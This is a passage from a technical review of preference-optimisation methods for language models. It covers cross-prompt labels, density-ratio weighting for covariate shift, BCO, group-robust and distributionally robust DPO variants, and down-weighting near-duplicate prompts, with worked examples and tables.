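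More recent work also examines how to choose labels. *ActiveDPO* adapts the approach to DPO and criticises earlier methods for assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains reward models on batches of 50 labels, tests them with two other reward models as judges, and repeats the process on 50 random splits of the data. Its result therefore depends less on any one split or judge than that of Shen and colleagues' study, which used five runs.

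### Do people have a common scale?

Labelling cross-prompt pairs assumes that people can judge answers to different questions by a common standard, which they may not have. Someone can say which of two answers about eggs is better but have no stable opinion on whether a good answer about eggs is better than a good poem. The label might then depend on which subject the annotator likes more.

The agreement rates that Bansal and colleagues report suggest that this problem is real but limited. The table shows how often human annotators agreed with each other and with ChatGPT.

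| Data | Humans, same prompt | Humans, different prompts | Human and ChatGPT, same prompt | Human and ChatGPT, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| Dialogues | 70.1% | 68.8% | 72% | 71% |

Agreement was lower across prompts in every case, although the accuracy argument suggests it should be higher. The drop was small except among people judging summaries. With only 2,000 human comparisons in total, the differences are uncertain, but people clearly did not choose at random.

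Annotators can agree on a preference without judging the answers themselves. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing an answer to "how to cook fried rice?" with an answer to a question about stealing a neighbour's wifi. Annotators might all favour the rice answer because they disapprove of the wifi question, in which case the label would be no guide to how a model should answer that question. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the similarity of instructions to decide which pairs to compare.

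The wording of the annotators' question can change the scale. Most people would choose the vague egg answer over the lottery answer, "Nobody can predict them", if asked which response is more useful, but they might choose the lottery answer if asked which response better answers its own question, because it is correct and complete. Bansal and colleagues used the latter wording, which reduces the effect of one question being easier than another. That wording is probably better for training a model to answer whatever users ask.

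People may also find some qualities easier to compare across prompts than others. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) separates the part of a reward that depends only on the response from the part that depends on both the response and the prompt. Clear grammar belongs mainly to the first part, and a correct boiling time belongs to the second. Annotators can probably compare grammar across almost any two prompts. If they rely on qualities like this when the subjects are very different, cross-prompt labels may teach a model to write well without teaching it much about correctness.

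### When a label can replace a small weight

A real label can make a pair useful even when its prompts are far apart, at least for reward models trained on consistent simulated labels and for summaries labelled by ChatGPT. There is then less reason to give the pair a small weight because of distance alone. A low weight may still make sense if annotators disagree about the pair or seem to be judging the questions instead of the answers.

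For pairs without labels, a developer could also use the 73% agreement rate to give RPO's constructed comparisons a soft label of 0.73, instead of treating the label as certain. If that probability applied to every such comparison, β were 0.1 and the missing Z(x) terms cancelled, the best margin would be about 10. With a certain label it is infinite, even if the similarity weight is small.

None of these studies tested how the value of a label changes with prompt distance. A direct test would be to collect human labels for cross-prompt pairs at several distances, then train one model on those labels and another on RPO's constructed labels, using the same pairs and loss. If the human labels helped equally at every distance while the constructed ones became less useful with distance, the main problem with distant pairs would be the lack of human judgement. If both became less useful, the difference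 between the prompts would be at least part of the problem, and there would still be a reason to weight pairs by similarity even with human labels.

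## Weighting towards a target distribution of prompts

A developer who has only ordinary preference pairs can still weight them by how well their prompts represent the ones the finished model will receive. If cooking questions make up 10% of the training set but 60% of what users ask, unweighted training minimises the average loss over a mix of prompts very different from the one users send.

### Covariate shift and the density ratio

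Statisticians call this problem covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines it as a difference between the inputs in training and in use, while the distribution of outputs for any given input stays the same. In preference optimisation, the input is the prompt. The developer wants a low average loss over the target prompts:

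target loss = Σ p_target(x) × loss(x)

Here p_target(x) is how common prompt x is in use, and p_train(x) is how common it is in the training data. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_train(x) gives

target loss = Σ p_train(x) × [p_target(x) / p_train(x)] × loss(x)

This is an average over the training prompts, with each loss multiplied by the ratio in brackets, called the density-ratio weight. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the identity to Shimodaira (2000). In the example, a cooking pair gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.10 = 6, and any other pair gets 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44. The weighted data match the target mix of topics, but 1,000 pairs have an effective sample size of only about 265.

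*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) derives the weight by splitting the ratio for a labelled example into a ratio for the input and a ratio for the label given the input. Under covariate shift, the second ratio is 1. A preference pair also contains two responses, so its ratio has a third factor, for how likely those responses are given the prompt. A weight based only on prompts is therefore exact if the training and target data have the same kinds of responses to each prompt and the same preferences between them. If crowd workers labelled the pairs but hospital staff will use the model, weighting medical prompts more heavily won't correct for differences between the two groups' preferences.

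Even a correct weight may change little if the policy can fit every prompt, which is the condition under which the invariance result for DPO applies. This is consistent with an earlier result on density ratios. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that Shimodaira found the density ratio to be the best weight, given enough data, for a misspecified model, meaning one that cannot fit the truth exactly.

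### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Nobody can count how often each exact prompt will occur, because most prompts occur only once. A developer can instead estimate the ratio from embeddings:

1. Collect a sample of target prompts and a sample of training prompts.
2. Compute an embedding for each prompt.
3. Train a classifier to predict which sample an embedding came from.
4. Convert the classifier's probability into a weight.

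If c(x) is the predicted probability that prompt x came from the target sample, the weight is

w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (number of training prompts / number of target prompts)

The numbers in the last factor are the sizes of the two samples used to train the classifier. If the samples are the same size, the factor is 1, so a prompt with c(x) = 0.5 gets a weight of 1 and one with c(x) = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

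This differs from weighting each training prompt by its distance to the nearest target prompt. If the training data already match the target, a perfect classifier gives every prompt a probability of 0.5 and therefore a weight of 1. A weight based on distance alone could still favour some topics, because it doesn't account for how common each topic is in the training data.

Converting the classifier's probability to a weight magnifies small errors when the probability is close to 1. With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99. The classifier may also separate the samples by something irrelevant, such as a greeting that one website adds to every prompt. Many training prompts would then get weights close to zero even though their subjects match the target.

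Raising the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1 can reduce the damage. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also traces this method to Shimodaira. At λ = 1 the weight is the full ratio, and at λ = 0 every weight is 1. Values in between make the weights less variable but leave some mismatch with the target.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

The clearest use of density-ratio weights in preference training is for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced BCO, which trains on single responses rated this way. BCO treats β times a response's log-ratio as a reward r, and trains the policy so that r works as the score of a classifier separating good responses from bad ones.

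The method rests on an inequality. For a chosen response with reward r₁ and a rejected response with reward r₂,

−log σ(r₁ − r₂) < −log σ(r₁) − log σ(−r₂)

The left side is the DPO loss. The right side is an upper bound on that loss and has one term for each response, so a program can compute the terms separately. For the earlier egg pair, at β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.554 and the bound is 1.24. Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a constant δ from both rewards. They set δ halfway between the average reward of the thumbs-up responses and that of the thumbs-down responses.

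For the sum to be a ceiling on the DPO loss over a whole dataset, both terms must cover the same prompts. Real feedback rarely meets this condition. If users like a model's writing and dislike its code, most thumbs-up examples will be about writing and most thumbs-down examples about coding. The first version of the paper, from April 2024, therefore weighted the thumbs-down examples to match the thumbs-up prompts. The full loss is

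loss = average over thumbs-up of [−log σ(r − δ)] + average over thumbs-down of [−w(x) × log σ(−(r − δ))]

w(x) = p_up(x) / p_down(x)

The thumbs-up prompts are the target, and the thumbs-down prompts are the data to reweight. A classifier on prompt embeddings estimates w(x) as described above. The weight is outside the sigmoid, so it does not change the effective β.

### Writing and coding

Suppose a developer has 1,000 thumbs-up examples, 80% about writing and 20% about coding, and 1,000 thumbs-down examples, 30% about writing and 70% about coding. The thumbs-down weights are 0.80 / 0.30 = 2.67 for writing and 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29 for coding.

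Without these weights, the policy can reduce the loss by learning the topic instead of the quality of the answer. There are 200 good coding responses and 700 bad ones, so if the policy gave every coding response the same score, the best value of r − δ would be log(200 / 700) = −1.25. For writing, it would be log(800 / 300) = 0.98. At β = 0.1, this difference in scores is a gap of 22 in the log-ratio. Training would lower the scores of coding responses as a group without teaching the model to write better code.

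The weights remove this incentive. The 700 bad coding responses now count as 200, the same as the good ones, and the 300 bad writing responses count as 800. The best score based on topic alone is 0 for both, so the policy can improve only by distinguishing good responses from bad ones within each topic.

However, the 1,000 thumbs-down examples now have an effective sample size of only about 457. Coding also falls from 45% to 20% of the total weight across both kinds of feedback, although the model fails most often on coding. The 700 coding failures contain much of the information about what to fix, and each now has less than a third of its original weight.

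The developer can avoid most of this drawback by choosing another target. Removing the topic incentive only requires both sides to have the same mix of prompts, which need not be the mix in the thumbs-up data. If both sides match the combined data, writing prompts get 55% of the weight and coding prompts get 45%.

| Target | Thumbs-up weights (writing, coding) | Thumbs-down weights (writing, coding) | Effective thumbs-up examples | Effective thumbs-down examples | Coding share |
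|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up prompts | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.67, 0.29 | 1,000 | 457 | 20% |
| All rated prompts | 0.69, 2.25 | 1.83, 0.64 | 719 | 771 | 45% |
| Thumbs-down prompts | 0.38, 3.50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 390 | 1,000 | 70% |

Matching the combined data spreads the loss of effective examples more evenly and keeps coding at its original share. Matching the thumbs-down prompts gives most of the weight to coding, but relies heavily on only 200 good coding responses. The published BCO weight corresponds to the first row, but the BCO paper's argument for matching would support any of the three.

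### Experiments and software

Jung and colleagues tested the weighting in the first version of their paper, on data whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down prompts differed. Their June 2025 revision leaves out the weighting and those tests, so its results are for BCO without prompt matching.

One of the revised experiments comes close to the situation the weighting was meant for. Jung and colleagues took 7,221 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses. Each prompt had two responses with different helpfulness scores. They labelled a response thumbs-up if it scored 4, the highest score, and thumbs-down if it scored lower. This produced 14,442 examples, of which 38.65% were thumbs-up.

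Since the two scores always differ, no prompt can have two thumbs-up responses. So about 5,580 prompts have one of each, and the other 1,640 or so have two thumbs-down responses. These harder prompts supply about 37% of the thumbs-down examples and none of the thumbs-up ones. The researchers repeated thumbs-up examples to balance the totals, but the thumbs-down examples still include prompts that the thumbs-up examples lack.

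BCO nevertheless beat DPO on this dataset with all four language models, as judged by GPT-4o. The results were less consistent on separate chat tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, BCO scored 28.61 and DPO 25.99 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but BCO scored 30.54 and DPO 30.95 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. BCO can therefore work well without prompt matching when most prompts have both kinds of feedback. These results give little evidence about datasets in which good and bad responses come from largely different topics, where the weights should matter more.

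Developers can still use the weighting through TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for version 1.12, BCO is an experimental feature. The trainer matches prompts only if the developer supplies a function that computes embeddings. By default, the classifier trains on a sample of 1,024 prompts, so a topic that makes up 0.1% of the data would appear about once, which is too few to estimate a weight for it.

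TRL also limits each ratio to between 0.5 and 10 by default, so the coding weight in the example would be 0.5 instead of 0.29. The table compares the limited ratio with the full ratio and with its square root (λ = 0.5).

| Treatment of the thumbs-down examples | Writing weight | Coding weight | Coding share of their weight | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70% | 1,000 |
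| Square root of the ratio | 1.63 | 0.53 | 43% | 747 |
| TRL's default limits | 2.67 | 0.50 | 30% | 573 |
| Full ratio | 2.67 | 0.29 | 20% | 457 |

The limits keep more of the coding failures but leave the match incomplete. The bad coding responses count as 350 and the good ones as 200, so the policy still has some incentive to lower the scores of coding responses as a group. To measure the effect of prompt matching, a developer can train twice with the same settings, with and without the embedding function, and compare the results on writing and coding separately.

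### Prompts missing from the training data

Density-ratio weights can only change how much existing training examples count. If 5% of users write in Welsh but the training set contains no Welsh prompts, the ratio for a Welsh prompt is 0.05 / 0, which is undefined, and there is no Welsh example to weight. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* states the requirement as P ≪ Q, meaning that anything with positive probability under the target distribution P must also have positive probability under the training distribution Q.

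Training on English pairs may still improve Welsh answers, because the model uses the same parameters for both languages. The developer can strengthen this effect by giving more weight to English questions on the subjects that Welsh users ask about. But English pairs, however they are weighted, cannot show whether annotators prefer formal or informal Welsh.

Very rare kinds of prompt cause a milder version of the problem. If two of 1,000 training prompts are in Welsh and the target share is 5%, each of the two gets a weight of 25. The effective number of examples in the whole dataset then falls from 1,000 to about 464, and one wrong label would affect half of the Welsh data. TRL's limit of 10 would reduce the harm from a wrong label, but Welsh would then have only about 2% of the total weight. Much of the theory also doesn't cover such cases. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation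 and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, much of it assumes that the ratio has a fixed upper limit or that its exact values are known.

Normalising the weights can hide missing prompts. After the developer rescales the weights to average 1, the training loss appears to cover all target use, although it covers only the 95% that is in English. A better check is to embed a sample of target prompts and look for those with no close training prompt. If there are many, the developer needs to collect new preference pairs.

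### Frequent prompts and minority users

Weighting towards the most common prompts can also make the model worse for people whose prompts are rare. Suppose a developer deliberately made Welsh pairs 10% of the training set, although only 2% of users' prompts are in Welsh. The density-ratio weight is then 0.2 for Welsh pairs and 1.09 for the others, which removes four-fifths of the influence that the developer meant the Welsh pairs to have.

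If the policy has to compromise between Welsh and other prompts, giving the Welsh examples less weight makes it fit the Welsh preferences less closely. The same can happen to a rare task, such as help with a little-used programming language. Poor answers may then drive those users away, so the next sample of target prompts would contain even fewer of their questions.

A developer can use the density ratio with a target that is not based on traffic, such as one in which Welsh makes up 10% of prompts or medical emergencies make up a larger share than they do in traffic. The formula stays the same, but someone has to decide how much each group of users should matter.

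### Protecting the worst-served group

Group-robust methods avoid fixing that decision in advance. They give more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this idea to DPO. Their method, GR-DPO, minimises the largest of the groups' average DPO losses:

loss = max over groups g of [average DPO loss on group g]

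The groups can be sets of users, such as people from different countries, or kinds of prompt, such as mathematics and chemistry. The program also adds the group's name or description to each prompt, so the model can learn to answer the same question differently for different groups.

Training starts with a weight α for each group. At every step, the program picks a group with probability proportional to its size, then draws a preference pair from that group. It increases the group's α according to the loss on that pair, rescales all the α values to add up to 1, and updates the policy. The policy's step size is proportional to α divided by the group's share of the data. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data and both have an α of 0.5, each pair from the smaller group has nine times the weight of a pair from the larger one.

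The earlier example of two prompts that share one margin shows both the benefit and the drawback of weighting. Annotators prefer the long answer 75% of the time on prompt A and 40% on prompt B.

| Objective | Fitted preference for the long answer | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.735 | 0.682 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

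Equal weights would have left B worse off than before training. The robust objective prevents this by setting the margin to 0, but the policy then learns nothing about either prompt. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the average and the worst case. Adding the group to the prompt can avoid the conflict if it lets the policy learn a different margin for each group.

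A high loss also does not always mean that a group is badly served. If annotators in one group split evenly on every pair, even the ideal policy has a loss of 0.693 on that group. GR-DPO may keep adding weight to this group although there is nothing more to learn from it, while a group with clearer preferences and a lower loss could still benefit from training.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on opinion data from groups around the world. Compared with non-robust methods, GR-DPO significantly improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups. This is direct evidence that group weights can help minorities, but the method requires a group label for each example. Clusters of prompt embeddings could replace these labels when groups correspond to topics, but they would not separate users who ask the same questions and want different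 answers.

### Guarding against an unknown shift

Distributionally robust methods prepare for a range of possible targets rather than a single one by minimising the loss under the worst distribution in a set close to the training data. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) builds this set from changes in the shares of different groups, the prompts within each group, and people's preferences. None of the earlier robust DPO methods in its comparison has a separate component for changes in prompts.

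For groups, the developer sets a limit on how far the shares can move from those in the data. If the data are 80% writing and 20% coding and the limit is 0.1, the share of coding can range from 10% to 30%. Training then uses the mix in that range with the highest loss. This is less extreme than GR-DPO, which could put all the weight on coding.

TPO changes each prompt's embedding slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains on the changed version with the same two responses and the same label. The policy therefore learns to keep its preference when the prompt varies a little. The developer doesn't need a sample of target prompts, but the method relies on the original label still being right for the changed prompt. That is reasonable for paraphrases but not for negated requests, such as the two about a cake with and without nuts. Small changes also can't supply preferences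 for prompts very different from those in the dataset, such as Welsh requests when the dataset has none.

Jian and Yang report that TPO performed about as well as, or better than, standard DPO and other robust versions under several kinds of shift. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the learned parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the size of the smallest group, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound would therefore take 16 times as many examples from that group, so robust training does not remove the need to collect data from minority groups.

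Kim and colleagues argue that a robust method that considers changes to the whole dataset may give weight to very unlikely prompts and learn more slowly from the ones that matter. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore treats the prompts and responses as reliable and guards only against errors in the preferences. For an observed preference probability q, it trains on the worst value within √[ρ × q × (1 − q)] of q, where the developer chooses ρ.

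With ρ = 0.04 and β = 0.1, a 75% preference on prompt A becomes 66%, and the best margin falls from 11.0 to 6.8. The 40% preference on B becomes 49.8%, which moves the best margin from −4.1 to almost 0. DPO-PRO therefore changes the policy less where annotators disagree. When each pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1 and the method is identical to DPO unless the developer smooths the labels.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with noise added to the preferences, and on a public health task. They found that it was more robust to the noise than DPO and earlier distributionally robust methods. These results support protecting against bad labels, but the experiments didn't test a change in prompts. Treating prompts as reliable makes sense when the developer controls which prompts the model will receive. It is harder to justify for a public chatbot, whose users may ask very different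 questions from those in the training set.

### Selecting pairs for a target task

A developer can also select training pairs by their similarity to a target task and discard the rest. The right test would compare the selected pairs with a random subset of the same size, both on the target task and on other tasks. A limited search found no study that did this for preference pairs.

Recent work on data selection mostly uses criteria other than similarity to a target prompt distribution. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps pairs for which an already trained policy gives the two responses similar rewards. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) selects pairs using separate preferences for different aspects of a response. *Data-DPO* (2026) selects data for a target, but the target is a particular model, and the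 data are examples for supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. As *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* points out, many methods for selecting supervised data are unsuitable for preference datasets or work less well on them.

Selecting only the examples most typical of the target can also overrepresent its most common prompts. In the earlier example, the target is 80% writing and 20% coding, and every thumbs-down writing example has a higher density ratio than every thumbs-down coding example. If the developer kept the 300 examples with the highest ratios, all 300 would be about writing. To get the 240 writing and 60 coding examples that match the target, the developer would need to set a quota for each topic or sample examples in proportion to their weights.

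## Down-weighting near-duplicate prompts

A developer without a sample of target prompts can still down-weight near-duplicate prompts in the training set. The set might contain dozens of prompts made from one template, such as "Write a product description for" followed by different items. If these prompts have similar gradients, their training steps reinforce each other, and an unusual preference that annotators show only on this template could spread to answers on other subjects.

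### One over the number of neighbours

A simple remedy is to give prompt i the outside weight

w_i = 1 / n_i

where n_i is the number of training prompts within a chosen distance of prompt i, including prompt i itself. A prompt with no neighbours gets a weight of 1, and a tight group of any size gets a total weight of 1.

Suppose that 60 of 100 prompts share a template and lie within the chosen distance of each other, while the other 40 have no neighbours. The table also includes a milder version that divides by the square root of n_i.

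| Weight on each template prompt | Template's share | Share of the other 40 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 60% | 40% | 100 |
| 1/√60 = 0.129 | 16% | 84% | 56 |
| 1/60 = 0.017 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 42 |

These weights can reverse what a policy learns if all 100 prompts share one margin. If the long answer is preferred 75% of the time on the template and 40% elsewhere, as in the earlier two-prompt example, the fitted preference for it is 61% without weights, so the policy favours long answers on every prompt. The weight 1/n_i lowers the fitted preference to 41%, so the policy favours short answers, even on the template.

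Deleting 59 of the 60 template prompts would produce the same shares as weighting each one by 1/60, and would cut training time by more than half. But it would discard 59 labels, so the template's preference would depend on a single judgement. Weighting keeps all the labels and averages them.

If the distance threshold is too large, all cooking questions count as duplicates of each other. Even a small threshold may group a request for a birthday cake with nuts and one for a cake without. A garbled prompt may have no neighbours, in which case it and any mistake in its label get 60 times the weight of a template prompt.

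### When repetition is worth more than a new prompt

Combining repeated judgements can correct individual errors. If each annotator labels a pair correctly with probability q, and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). At q = 0.75, this is 0.84.

An accuracy of 75% is a plausible figure for illustration. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in five open preference datasets with a separate reward model, which agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of them. The reward model makes mistakes too, so the rate of disagreement is not the labels' error rate.

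Suppose a developer has one label on a pair and can afford two more. They could collect both on the same pair and take the majority, or label one pair on each of two new prompts. Count a right label as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and let v be the importance of each new prompt relative to the old one. The expected gains are

repetition: 2q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

new prompts: 2v(2q − 1)

Repetition is therefore worth more only if v is below q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. The last column of the table drops the assumption that a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, and treats all prompts as equally important.

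| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of the majority of three | Repetition wins if a new prompt's importance is below | Repetition wins if the harm of a wrong label, relative to the benefit of a right one, is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 84.4% | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.09 | 6.4 |

Money for labels is usually better spent on new prompts than on near-duplicates. Labelling near-duplicates makes sense when a mistake would be dangerous, as with questions about allergies, or when hardly anybody would ask the new prompts available. Near-duplicates already in the dataset don't compete for that money, because their labels are already paid for and keeping them takes only computation.

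The calculation assumes that the judgements' errors are independent. If the errors of any two judgements have a correlation of 0.2, 60 judgements are as precise as 60 / (1 + 59 × 0.2) = 4.7 independent ones. The template should then count as about 5 prompts, rather than 1 or 60, and would get 10% of the total weight.

Repeated scores from one language model are especially unlikely to be independent. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to score responses five times with random sampling, then averaged the scores. Training on these averages gave benchmark results 1.9 points lower than training on a single score produced without random sampling. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sampling added noise. Biases shared by the five scores would explain a lack of improvement from averaging, but not the lower results.

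Frequency can also be informative. If 60% of users really ask for product descriptions, the unweighted data already match the target population, and down-weighting by neighbour count would undo the match. For training text in general, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that near-duplicates raise the density of the data in one area, which can help if that area is valuable. But it also cites evidence that a model memorises an example more strongly the more often it appears, and that this effect grows with model size.

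### Experiments with more or fewer distinct prompts

A limited search found no experiment that removed near-duplicate prompts from a preference dataset and kept everything else the same. The closest controlled test is in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. When its researchers added distinct prompts to a preference dataset, DPO results improved on several benchmarks.

They then held the number of prompts at 64,000 and added more pairs. The dataset, UltraFeedback, has four responses to each prompt, so each prompt can yield up to six pairs. Going from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 left the average result about the same, with slight declines on GSM8K (school maths), DROP (reading comprehension) and AlpacaEval.

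This is good evidence that more pairs cannot replace more prompts, but it doesn't test repeated judgements. The extra pairs recombined the same four responses, so they added no new text. The repeated prompts were also exact copies, whereas near-duplicates at least vary the wording.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They fixed the number of annotated responses at 48,000 and divided them among varying numbers of prompts. They used the Anthropic dialogues and trained with Preference Ranking Optimization, which learns from a ranking of several responses. The table gives average reward-model scores.

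| Prompts | Responses per prompt | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 53.78 | 55.16 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 54.67 | 55.89 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 55.30 | 57.50 |

Fewer prompts with more responses each did better on both models. However, a ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, so the bottom row has three times as many comparisons as the top one. The additional responses also came from two other language models, which widened the range of answers. That may explain the difference from *Tulu 3*, where the extra pairs contained no new responses. A reward model ranked all the responses, so the experiment does not show what the same amount of human labelling would achieve.

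Song and colleagues also tested the choice of prompts at a fixed size. Starting from 6,000 prompts, they added another 6,000, chosen either at random or for having few word sequences in common with prompts already in the set. They compared the two choices in six settings, using two, three and four responses per prompt with each of two training methods. The diverse choice scored between 0.07 and 0.87 points higher in five settings and 0.44 points lower in the other. The average gain of 0.25 points is small enough that it could be due to chance. A stronger method might gain more, because the program compared each candidate with only two existing prompts at a time, and paraphrases can't be detected by counting shared words.

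Djuhera and colleagues made a larger saving by merging the five datasets and filtering the result. Merging created duplicates because TuluDPO, one of the five, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. Their final mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. All eight language models they trained had a higher average score over 14 benchmarks with UltraMix than with TuluDPO. For example, a version of Llama 3.1 scored 56.04 with UltraMix and 53.96 with TuluDPO.

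The researchers also filtered by prompt quality, reward and task, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing duplicates. Task balance seems to have mattered. An earlier mixture of 170,000 pairs did worse than TuluDPO at coding and following precise instructions, and the researchers recovered these losses by adding pairs back. The last 3,000 pairs added, on reasoning and information seeking, raised the Llama average from 55.36 to 56.04.

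Supervised training data provide a clearer test of diversity at a fixed budget. *Data-DPO* selected 10% of a set of image-and-text examples. Selecting only by the target model's learned preferences scored 92.33, lower than random selection at 95.30, apparently because the chosen examples were too alike. Adding a term that rewarded variety raised the score to 99.26.

None of these comparisons separates results for test prompts close to the training data from results for those far from it. Song and colleagues tested on the same collection of dialogues they trained on, while *Tulu 3* and Djuhera and colleagues used general benchmarks. A developer who down-weights a template should expect some loss on that template alongside any gain elsewhere, and an average over all test prompts could hide both. A proper test would compare training sets of the same size, one with near-duplicates and one without,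 and report results separately for the template, other familiar prompts and unfamiliar prompts.

### Prompts, responses and labels

Changing which prompts are in a dataset usually also changes the responses and labels, so a gain attributed to prompt diversity may have another cause. He and colleagues tried to separate these factors by varying one at a time. Better scoring of responses added 1.78 points to the average benchmark result, better prompt selection added 1.07, and better selection of response pairs added 2.46. Their prompt selection favoured prompts on which different models' responses received similar scores, and did not aim for diversity.

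To study the variety of responses, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared a pool of 30 language models with smaller pools. Using only the 15 largest models to generate responses substantially lowered DPO results, but a pool of the five largest and five smallest remained competitive with the full 30. A dataset can therefore lose useful variety even if its prompts stay the same.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had guidelines and information about the task, and it was largest when they had search engines and other tools as well. The three sets of examples had similar mixes of tasks, so the improvement probably came from better labels.

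Choosing informative prompts can also reduce the amount of data needed. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much a model's preferences vary between pairs of responses. Training on the top 10% gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while training on all the data peaked at 36.5%. The selected prompts might still include many near-duplicates, so this result is little evidence about the effect of removing them.

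### Deduplication in practice

Some developers remove similar prompts before preference training. The AI company 01.AI reports in its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) that it collected prompts from public datasets and generated harder ones, then removed duplicates by comparing short word sequences (n-grams) and embeddings and by random downsampling. It also sorted the prompts by subject, complexity and clarity of intent to balance the mix, and trained the model with DPO.

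Comparing n-grams finds prompts that share a template, while comparing embeddings can also find paraphrases with few words in common. Randomly downsampling the whole dataset would leave a template's share of the prompts unchanged on average, so downsampling would reduce repetition only if 01.AI applied it within groups of similar prompts.

Yi-Lightning debuted in sixth place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, in October 2024. The report gives no results for a version trained without deduplication, so the ranking is not evidence that deduplication helped.

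### An analogy from route planning

*SSPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The model proposes 256 routes through the same cities, and training compares each route's length with a weighted average of the other routes' lengths. Each of the other routes is weighted in proportion to 1 minus its cosine similarity to the route being compared, so near-copies of that route count for little.

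With 100 cities, the trained model's routes were 0.40% longer than those of a strong conventional solver, compared with 1.32% when all the weights were equal. Li and colleagues also derive when such weights reduce the variance of the average. Unequal weights by themselves increase the variance, as the effective number of examples suggests, so they help only if they remove enough of the correlation between similar routes. The same trade-off applies to neighbour counts. But SSPO's similar items are solutions to one problem, which correspond to responses rather than prompts, so its results are not evidence about removing similar prompts.

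### Combining neighbour counts with cross-prompt weights

Relative Preference Optimization gives close prompts more weight, while a neighbour count gives them less. The two rules are compatible because the neighbour count sets how much a region of prompts contributes to training, and the cross-prompt weight sets which answers a response is compared with. With u_i as the neighbour weight and w_ij as the cross-prompt weight, both outside the sigmoid, the loss is

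loss = −Σ_i u_i × Σ_j w_ij × log σ(β × m_ij)

Suppose five of the eight prompts in a batch come from one template and the distances between them are close to 0, while every other distance is 0.9. With τ at 0.5, 91% of the weight in each of these five prompts' rows goes to comparisons within the template. Setting u_i to 1/5 for these rows reduces their combined share of the total weight from 62.5% to 25%, but doesn't change the 91% within each row.

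The template's rejected responses need a separate correction. The other three prompts are still compared with all five of these responses, which therefore still have 51% of the total weight, down from 71%. Multiplying each w_ij by the neighbour weight of prompt j before normalising the row reduces their share to 25% as well. The template then counts as one prompt out of four on both sides of the comparison, and its answers are still compared mostly with each other.
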